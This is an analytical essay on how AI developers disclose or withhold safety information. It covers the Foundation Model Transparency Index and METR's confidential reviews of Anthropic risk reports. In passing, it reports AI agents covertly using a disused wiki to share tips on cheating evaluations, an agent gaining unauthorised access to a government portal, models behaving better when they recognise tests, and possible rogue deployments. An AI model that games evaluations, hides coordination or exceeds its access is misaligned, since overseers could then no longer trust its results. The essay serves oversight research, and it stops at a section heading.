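OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. The following month, OpenAI included the model's scores on some routine safety tests on a new public web page. xAI released Grok 4 that July, also without a system card, and published a model card about six weeks later.

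The model card DeepSeek published with V3.2 in December 2025 didn't mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says skipping such tests would be extremely irresponsible, but acknowledges that the company may have run them without publishing the results. DeepSeek does not appear to have published safety results for V3.2 since.

Readers therefore can't tell whether DeepSeek had anything to report, so they can't simply treat its silence as bad news. If DeepSeek ran no tests, outsiders should run them on the public weights. If it ran them and found something alarming, people already using the model need to know, and the company cannot recall the copies they have downloaded.

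A company can remove much of this ambiguity with a single sentence. At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said of unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked." Outsiders can't verify that either, but they know Anthropic claims to have searched. If it hadn't, Orr's statement would be false, whereas a company that says nothing has made no claim for which it could be held accountable.

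### Good reasons to withhold

Companies sometimes have good reasons not to publish. But each of the usual reasons covers only some kinds of information, and the company could nearly always still disclose something.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the company can usually still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, or how a safeguard works | How the model performed with and without the safeguard |
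| Hazardous detail | Dangerous questions and answers, or security flaws that nobody has fixed | That it ran the test, and the general result |
| Privacy | Users' conversations, or the names of people affected | Numbers of cases and anonymous descriptions |
| Cost to a small developer | A long report, or an expensive study | A list of the tests it has not run |

Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold a method but a poor one to withhold a bad score, since a competitor can't copy a score. This distinction is less clear when the result reveals the method. For example, if a company reported that a safeguard worked in every language except those missing from a certain dataset, competitors would learn which dataset it had used.

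The most serious of the four reasons for omitting a detail is that publishing it could be dangerous. This reason is also the easiest to abuse, because outsiders can't see what the company has left out. It can justify telling some readers less than others. Publicising the hole in the Medicare website before it was repaired might have helped other attackers, so OpenAI had reason to keep it from the public. That reason didn't apply to Services Australia, the only organisation that could repair the hole.

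Privacy rarely requires a company to withhold a finding entirely. A company that finds a dangerous pattern in customers' conversations can describe the pattern and say how often it occurred. If there are very few cases, even a description might identify someone, and the company may have to share the details only with a regulator.

A startup with five employees might not be able to afford a proper study of whether its model helps novices make weapons, since the study may need many human participants. It can still write "we have not tested this" at no cost. Large developers have much less of an excuse. In October 2026, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its own records for incidents, which is probably far more than most system cards cost to write.

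OpenAI gave a different reason for not writing a card for GPT-4.1, which amounted to saying that there was little new to report. That may be true of a model that is no more capable than one with a published card, but readers need some evidence of this, such as a comparison of the two models' scores.

### Signs of good faith

A good reason and a convenient excuse can produce the same gap in a document. What the company does about the gap is often more revealing, and outsiders can ask four questions about it:

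- Does the company state that it is withholding something, and why? Anthropic commits to doing so when it redacts a risk report, as with the one from August 2026. A specific reason is better evidence than a general one, because readers can ask whether it fits what is missing.
- Does it report results that make it look bad? This counts for most when the company does so before anyone else has found out.
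- Does it correct its errors, and identify the statement it is correcting? If it quietly replaces a figure, people who relied on the old one may never notice.
- Does it answer direct questions? A useful answer addresses what the questioner asked, or gives a reason for not doing so.

None of these questions is conclusive, since companies can imitate candour. But a company that wants to hide something important must either answer at least one of them badly or lie outright, which is riskier.

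OpenAI handled another incident in 2026 badly on several counts. Its agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in evaluations. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI officials knew about this but chose not to disclose it, and the company gave its reasons only after Reuters had reported the story. It then said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's statement omitted what the company had known and when it had learned of it, the facts that mattered most for judging its good faith.

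#### Llama 4

Meta only partly disclosed what it had left out. The label "experimental chat version" was a clue that the score belonged to another model, but Meta did not say that it had yet to publish a score for the downloadable model, or how many versions it had tried. It also didn't report the unfavourable result. The public learned the released model's rank because LMArena tested it. LMArena then published the evidence and explained what had gone wrong. When journalists asked, Meta confirmed that the version was optimised for chat, but said little else that would have helped a reader choose a model.

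This doesn't prove that Meta meant to deceive anyone. Its marketing staff may have thought the label was clear enough. But if Meta wanted readers to know how good the downloadable model was, it could have said in one sentence that the 1417 wasn't that model's score, instead of leaving others to point that out.

#### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's record here is better than it looks from the 84-day figure. It reported a very unfavourable fact that nobody else had discovered, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company later apologised and sent Kwon from the United States to answer questions in public, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

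OpenAI did less well at saying what it was withholding. On September 16, six days after the email, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six other incidents. Tom's Hardware observes that the post didn't seem to mention the Medicare breach. OpenAI described the six as an initial set, and its framework includes a "slow track" for cases that affect outsiders. But Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, with no fixed timetable for the slow track. The incidents that matter most to other people therefore have no deadline. OpenAI could have written, without naming anyone, that it was holding back several cases until website owners had secured the affected sites.

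The correction about credentials was also incomplete. In the passages that IT-Online reproduces, OpenAI lists the credentials without mentioning that in its email it had reported finding no evidence of access to any. Readers have to compare the two documents to discover that the company changed its account.

*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 25 that archived code from the website directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent might not have needed to get around any access controls. The agent's activity logs could have helped to settle this, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them. They share responsibility for that, though a possible police referral gave both a fair reason to be careful. On the whole, OpenAI's conduct looks more slow and disorganised than deceptive. Kwon told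 the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, and those organisations will be able to check whether it does so after any future breach.

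## Scoring companies on what they disclose

Working out whether a company acted in good faith over one incident can require reading a hundred pages of emails, and the verdict is hard to compare with verdicts on other companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Lambert criticised, is much simpler. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company has disclosed about its foundation model, a large general-purpose model that people build other products on, and give a point for each yes. The first three editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

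### From a question to a point

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes the first edition of the index, which scored companies on 100 questions, called indicators. Of these, 32 covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 33 covered the model itself, and 35 covered its distribution and use. The researchers picked one flagship model from each of ten companies and searched for information the companies had published by September 15, 2023. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed on 85.2% of the scores, and discussed the rest. Companies then had two weeks to object. Eight did, contesting about nine scores each, and gained 1.25 points on average.

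Since 2024, the team has asked companies to write reports that address every indicator. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, explain that this spares the researchers a long search and lets companies publish new information.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added an indicator called "model cost", which covers how much a company spent on building its model. Participating companies had four weeks to fill in a template that included an example of a good answer for each indicator. IBM wrote that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, with $4 million spent on processing data, $2 million on the final pre-training run, and the rest on experiments and later training. Two researchers independently scored each answer, and IBM had a week to respond to its draft scores. Only IBM and Writer,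 which sells AI to businesses, got the point for this indicator. Writer reported that its model had cost around $7–8 million.

IBM would keep the point even if the $10 million figure were wrong. In all three editions, the researchers compare a company's statements with the indicator's definition, and the scoring procedures they describe have no step for checking those statements against invoices or logs. The 2023 edition requires a developer to "explicitly state" the information or point to it. Bommasani and colleagues call public disclosures "verifiable by the researchers", which can only mean that the researchers can confirm what a company has published. They admit that they can't even confirm that the model a company calls its flagship is its most significant one.

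Some of the figures in the 2024 edition are inconsistent. Writer reported training its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days makes 1.8 million chip-hours, twice as many. Writer also reported 8.2 × 10^23 operations in total. At 910,000 chip-hours, each chip would have averaged about 250 trillion operations a second, or 80% of its rated speed, which is implausibly high. At 1.8 million, the average would be an ordinary 40%. The 910,000 is therefore probably an innocent mistake, but Bommasani and colleagues repeat it without comment. Readers can detect the mistake only because Writer published several related figures.

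For most indicators, a company needs only to state the fact to earn a point. A few are harder to satisfy with a false statement. A company that claims to have released its model's weights, a change log or terms of use must have put them where the team can find them.

The disclosed fact also doesn't have to reflect well on the company. In the team's example, a developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages. A developer that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it wouldn't earn the point.

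### The case against the index

GPT-4 came third in Stanford's 2023 index with 48 of 100 points, although OpenAI had declined to explain how it built the model. It earned 7 of the 32 points for what goes into a model and 41 of the other 68. In the corrected version of their critique, on EleutherAI's blog, Lambert and his co-authors argue that an index designed for researchers would have given GPT-4 zero. They think the Stanford index instead measures how well a company documents a commercial product.

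A score of zero seems too harsh, because OpenAI had published benchmark scores that outsiders could test, and application builders need to know the terms of use. But a reader who saw only the score of 48 would badly overestimate how much OpenAI had told researchers about building GPT-4.

The critics' objection about open weights is more serious. They calculated that a developer earns 3 of the index's 100 points for releasing its weights and training data, one for full access to the model and two for access to the data. The index's creators replied that developers who release weights score on six indicators, including the versioning protocol and the change log. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, scored on five of the six. Weights and data let outsiders check many of a developer's other claims, so it is odd that the weights earn no more points than a change log.

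The critics also rescored BLOOM-Z, an open model derived from BLOOM, and raised its score from 53 to 85. For example, the index had marked it as not disclosing who owned the computers used in training, but the critics say the paper on the model gives this information. BLOOM-Z also lost points for not disclosing how its makers handled user data, although they had no users. The index team said they would award those points to any developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything that someone might ask about.

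The critics had ties to BLOOM-Z, and two of the index's authors had contributed to BLOOM, so neither side was fully independent. The 85 is best read as the critics' case for the model, although anyone can check each correction against the published documents. The copy of the critique in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, is an older version in which BLOOM-Z gets 87%. It lacks the figures of 48 and 3 in 100, and includes the accusation that the index fails to distinguish open weights from closed ones.

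Later evidence suggests that missed documents were a problem. In 2025, the team tested an AI agent on six companies, having it search for the same information as the researchers. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found for an average of 8.

### What the authors changed

Lambert writes that index co-author Shayne Longpre privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to do something about transparency anyway. The 2025 edition was a much larger revision, with 55 new indicators, 36 adapted from old ones and 9 unchanged. Lambert was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators.

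Several changes address complaints in the critique. The critics had pointed out that a developer renting computers may not know how much energy they used. Such a developer can now earn the point by stating that it doesn't know and naming the supplier that does. The indicator on government inquiries, which the critics considered unfair to developers that had never received any, has been removed.

The team also now gives less credit for vague answers. A company could previously score by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

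The credit the index gives openness has hardly changed. A company earns one point for open weights, another for giving a third party direct access to the training data, and a third for describing the data well enough for others to recreate it. Wan and colleagues distinguish transparency, which is public access to information, from openness, which is public access to at least the weights. The distinction is coherent, but it means the index gives little credit for openness, which would let readers test much of the information companies disclose.

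### The 2025 results

The third edition scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 points.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
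| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 | |

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in any of the three editions. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. The team disclosed these partnerships and said they had not affected the results.

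Open-weight developers averaged 50 and closed ones 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the best-known open-weight developers on the list, averaged only 30. They let anyone download the model but disclose little about how they made it or how people use it. Writer, a closed-weight developer, scored 72, higher than DeepSeek, even though an outsider can test DeepSeek's model much more thoroughly.

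#### Why the average fell

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a 17-point drop in the average score from 2024. Most of the drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, from 55 to 49. The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers averaged under 22 in 2025.

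The 6-point average drop isn't a clean measure of companies' transparency over time either, because the questions changed and nobody knows how the companies would have scored on the old ones. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, while the other seven companies' scores fell by an average of nearly 15.

Some of the decline is real, because scores fell on indicators that stayed the same. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. Neither disclosed the equivalent facts in 2025. Mistral lost its point for open weights because its flagship had changed from an open model to a closed one.

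Companies also cooperated less in 2025, when 7 of the 23 companies the team contacted agreed to write reports, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. Those seven averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. A company writing its own report can reveal things that no search would find, such as an organisation chart. Companies that decline may also be more secretive in general. To separate these two explanations for the gap, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released code. Companies that wrote their own reports scored an average of 4.6 out of 6 on these, against 3.5 for the others. This difference is much smaller than the one in total scores, so cooperation itself probably explains a good deal of the gap in the totals.

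Companies can also raise their scores by disputing them with the team. Across all 13 companies, scores rose by an average of nearly 10 points after the companies had seen the drafts, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company can also avoid a low score by declining to take part, unless the team decides to score it anyway. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined and have no score for 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

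### Points for letting others check

A few of the 2025 indicators score companies on whether outsiders could test their results or had already done so. These indicators come closest to rewarding verifiable claims.

The team's standard for reproducibility is fairly strict. A company must publish the code and prompts that someone else would need to run the test again. There are separate indicators for tests of what the model can do, tests of its risks and tests of its safeguards:

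- Twelve of the 13 companies published results on capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for outsiders to reproduce them.
- Four companies published results on risks when they released the model (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI). Only IBM's were reproducible.
- Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI), and none of those results was reproducible.

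No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's capabilities, so readers can't rule out that the model memorised test answers. Trade secrets are a weak excuse for this omission, because a company could publish the percentage of overlap without releasing any of the data. The percentage would be hard to verify, but by publishing it the company would at least be claiming to have measured the overlap.

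One further indicator covers which external organisations tested the model before release, and another covers which parties the company contracted to evaluate risks. Five companies named their contractors: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Readers then know whom to ask, but the definition doesn't require the company to publish what the evaluator found, so a company could earn the point even if its evaluator was alarmed.

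Even a reproducible result may be for a different model from the one being assessed. Wan and colleagues were assessing IBM's flagship, Granite 3.3, but the risk scores they quote are for Granite 3.0. Those scores cover seven kinds of risk, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. They don't show whether Granite 3.3 did as well, which a customer choosing the newer model would want to know.

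### Playing for points

Lambert and his co-authors predicted that the index would become a "pay-to-win game". Companies with money would hire people to write a document for each item on the checklist, whether or not it was informative, and small developers and independent researchers would lose out.

"The Foundation Model Transparency Index" warned in 2023 that companies might game the index by disclosing a little more on the easiest indicators, or by stating that they withheld certain information and giving a reason. The index's own rules made the second tactic possible, since a developer could earn a point by disclosing that it did not share the information. This rule can't have been applied to every indicator, however, because GPT-4 got no points for data size, compute hardware or compute usage, even though OpenAI openly refused to disclose them.

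So far, the prediction that richer companies would score higher looks wrong. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI could easily afford staff to write reports, yet they scored between 31 and 41 in 2025, while two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Businesses that buy AI take on some of its risks, which may be why companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed more. Bommasani and colleagues report that some companies took part in 2024 because customers had asked about transparency.

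There is more evidence for the worry that companies write documents for the score. In 2025, almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the format of the example in the template. They still had substance. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did, and only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data. Other AI companies are known to buy such data but would not list their sources. Still, IBM's answers show that a company can learn exactly what the scorers want to see, and a company with less to disclose could copy the same format.

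Answers can also get longer without getting more informative. Anthropic's 2025 entry repeats one stock sentence for 27 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive advantage. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals, such as that publishing its total computing power alongside other details could help competitors work out its methods. Readers can at least dispute that argument, so it is a better sign of good faith than a stock sentence. But Google rightly got no point for disclosing its computing power, because readers still don't know the figure.

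#### Transparency-washing

A company can also use real disclosures to deflect scrutiny. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites the legal scholar Zalnieriute, who calls this transparency-washing and argues that a focus on transparency can distract from the power of large technology companies. An AI company might, for example, publish its data workers' wages and then argue that this makes a minimum wage unnecessary. The index acknowledges this risk but suggests that disclosure rules may suit a young industry better than stricter regulation, which could hurt small and open developers most.

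The critics replied that the index makes washing easier by giving companies a rubric. They noted that a company could have scored 82 in 2023 just by matching the disclosures that at least one competitor had already made. But a company that did this honestly would have had to publish a lot, including its energy use and its instructions to data workers, and readers would have been much better informed, whatever its motive. It would become washing when the company cited the 82 as evidence that its model was safe, which no indicator measures.

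The 2024 edition is fair evidence that the index can prompt useful disclosure. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added about 14 points to the average score. Some of this took little effort to disclose, such as statements that a company used no outside data workers. But six companies disclosed new information about the computing power they had used, and AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model under assessment.

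### What a high score is worth

A score of 95 is good evidence that IBM has published specific answers to nearly all the questions, but only weak evidence that the answers are true. Publishing more statements that someone could contradict gives IBM a reason to be careful, but an outsider can't tell a careful estimate of $4 million from a guess.

A company's total score can mislead a reader who is interested in one topic. Anthropic scored 46 and DeepSeek 32, but DeepSeek earned four of the nine points for computing power and Anthropic earned none, so someone studying the energy used in training would learn more from DeepSeek. Anthropic would be much more useful to someone studying how people use chatbots, because it earned three of the five points for usage data and DeepSeek earned none. Both readers would learn more from the reports, which the team publishes in full, than from the totals.

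Good faith is hardest to infer from a score. The invented candid developer and the selective one, which hid its Swahili result, would probably each get the point for publishing a risk evaluation. The omission could show up in the index only if an indicator happened to cover languages. A company gives better evidence of good faith when it discloses something to its own disadvantage that no competitor discloses, and IBM has done some of that. A low score doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may have honest reasons for withholding information or may not have bothered to fill in the form.

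Scores could soon rise because of legal requirements rather than good faith. Wan and colleagues expected disclosure about training data to improve from 2026 because EU law now requires summaries of that data, like the one OpenAI has since published for GPT-6 Astra. They had designed their indicators to match the EU's template, so a company that publishes a summary only because the law requires it could earn the same points as one that would have published it anyway.

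## Outside reviewers who see evidence the public cannot

Stanford's scorers can confirm that a company has published a statement, but not that the statement is true. A private reviewer has a better chance of finding out, because the company shares documents, data or models that it keeps from everyone else. The two sides usually sign a confidentiality agreement first. The company then shares some internal records and a draft of its report, including the passages it plans to remove. The reviewer asks questions, may interview staff or test the model, and writes an assessment. The company often reads the assessment before publication to check for confidential information. The public gets the reviewer's opinion and whatever evidence the company is willing to release.

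METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published enough of these reviews to show how their terms have changed. Its access was limited at first, when its staff tested GPT-4 while still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that ARC would have to test the final version of the model, and fine-tune it independently, before anyone could reliably judge its risky abilities.

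By the time of GPT-5, in 2025, METR was receiving confidential information and leaving some of it out of its report. METR's Lucas Sato said in an online discussion that the report omitted details of a checklist OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of these omissions had affected METR's conclusions. Readers couldn't confirm this, but they knew what kind of material was missing and whether the reviewer thought it mattered.

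### A checklist and one interview

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report came out in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible, and published the report with METR's review and an internal one.

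According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report on August 20 that showed the planned redactions. The team also received the internal review, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. Team members could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

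METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's opinion would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability being tested. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read them, a sensible precaution because an employee might recognise a false answer that METR could not.

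| What METR wanted to establish | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the checklist answers were true | Sought interviews with employees who had not seen them | One interview before publication, with no substantial inconsistencies |
| Whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning | Asked for details | Anthropic had first called the pressure negligible, then found that it might not have been |
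| How much more effective computing power had gone into newer models | Asked how Anthropic had calculated it | METR could not directly verify the estimates |
| Whether Anthropic's monitoring was accurate | Asked for evidence and considered running its own test | Anthropic supplied evidence, and METR decided that its own test would add little |
| Whether any employee had blown the whistle | Asked | Anthropic replied that it had received no relevant reports of violations |

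The answer about training pressure is the best argument for this kind of review. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which works less well if training has taught the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic gave METR a wrong answer because of internal miscommunication, then revised its report after METR's question prompted it to recheck. Readers of the published report could not have asked that question, and Anthropic might not have thought to ask it.

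The interviews were much weaker. Anthropic had put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could also approach other employees privately, but it had managed to speak to only one. METR acknowledged at the time that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points, and that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. It might therefore well have missed deliberate deception, even though it could catch honest mistakes.

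METR also considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added that it had shown METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power. Readers therefore learned that the estimate existed and that METR found it relevant, but not what it was.

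Anthropic read METR's review before publication, as their confidentiality agreement required, and made no changes to it. But Anthropic had already improved its own risk report in response to earlier drafts of the review. One of those drafts listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9. Readers got a better risk report, but they couldn't see most of the problems it had when Anthropic thought it was ready for review.

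### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR dealt with that problem in 2026 by publishing two versions of each review. In March, it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, first as Anthropic had submitted it on February 11 and again after Anthropic had revised it. METR recommended that readers use the first review. It had also seen five passages that were missing from the public version (METR, 2026).

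METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It worried most that the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests and behaved better as a result. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The May review was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company argued that models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. METR would probably have disagreed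 with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

In both cases, METR's agreement depended partly on facts that anyone could observe after release. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have those facts yet, and may never get them for a model it uses only internally. METR's private access was more valuable for finding faults in the argument. An outsider reading a summary of the survey would have had little chance of spotting the miscounted response.

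The May review also showed that a check of redactions can miss evidence left out of a report altogether. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the report. But the company had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research, and METR did not review whether leaving this out was appropriate. Unlike a redaction, this kind of omission leaves no mark in the text, so a report with no redactions can disclose less than a report with five.

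### Four companies and a silent exit

METR also tried assessing several companies together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

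METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve that report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

Every question METR sent the companies also had to have an obvious connection to misalignment, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail. This left METR little room to discover dangers it hadn't already thought of. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the answers, which made it less likely that a colleague would notice something the group had missed.

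The report opens with a statement that, except where METR notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful because if a company had suppressed a decisive fact, METR could publish the statement only by lying or making a serious error. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without the report explicitly noting it.

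The most damaging concession was that any company could withdraw without the public finding out. Suppose six companies had joined, and the two with the most alarming evidence had left before approving any of it. Readers would have seen a report on the other four and might have taken them as typical of the industry. There is no evidence that any company left. METR could remove the doubt in future by announcing the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

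METR also disclosed that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to encourage comparisons between companies, which might have been useful to a customer or regulator. These admissions count in METR's favour, but they are also evidence that companies can influence a report even without a veto.

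### The November assessment of acceleration

In its largest investigation of a single company, METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and by how much. If it was, dangerous abilities might appear faster than anyone could prepare for them. METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published it on November 5.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR's description of what it could see. METR had test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, records of how much code people had written, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for information. The published list is a summary because Anthropic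 redacted the detailed one.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

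METR's overall range is wider than the interval for the index, which makes sense because the index could be measuring the wrong thing. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

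METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, most of which it attributed to Anthropic's use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a best guess of about 80%, with great uncertainty. METR also found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress within the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more information.

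A reviewer can also keep people from giving a misleading number too much weight. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

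#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In posts reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" and that the public therefore "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on them. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, includes METR's account of how it handled the gaps. METR drew up a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It stated that the table or other parts of the text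 described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Such a table is better than a general statement that something is missing, because readers can see which conclusions have public support. They still can't weigh the hidden evidence themselves. METR acknowledged this and added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. This left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very unsure how to put the evidence together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. So readers have to trust both that METR saw the evidence and that it interpreted the ambiguous parts well.

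Part of the estimate may become easier to check. METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in its system card for Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer, unreleased models. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed apart from one jump. If Anthropic releases the newer models, outsiders will be able to run at least the public benchmarks on them and see whether the scores are plausible. They still won't be able to check the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted and which matters more for predicting what happens next.

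#### The August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said publicly about acceleration in its August risk report, three months earlier. Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other non-public data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reports.

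Anthropic's figure of less than twofold and METR's figure of twofold measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Anthropic compared research with and without AI. METR compared the pace of improvement in October with the pace in earlier years, and attributed only part of the change to AI. METR's criticism therefore depends on its reading of the private material, and it isn't an accusation of bad faith.

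This is the clearest case of a private reviewer publicly contradicting a risk report, but the correction took nearly three months. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so a correction that late may reach readers when the next report is almost due. An outside review wasn't guaranteed either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested one, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

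#### McCandlish's defence

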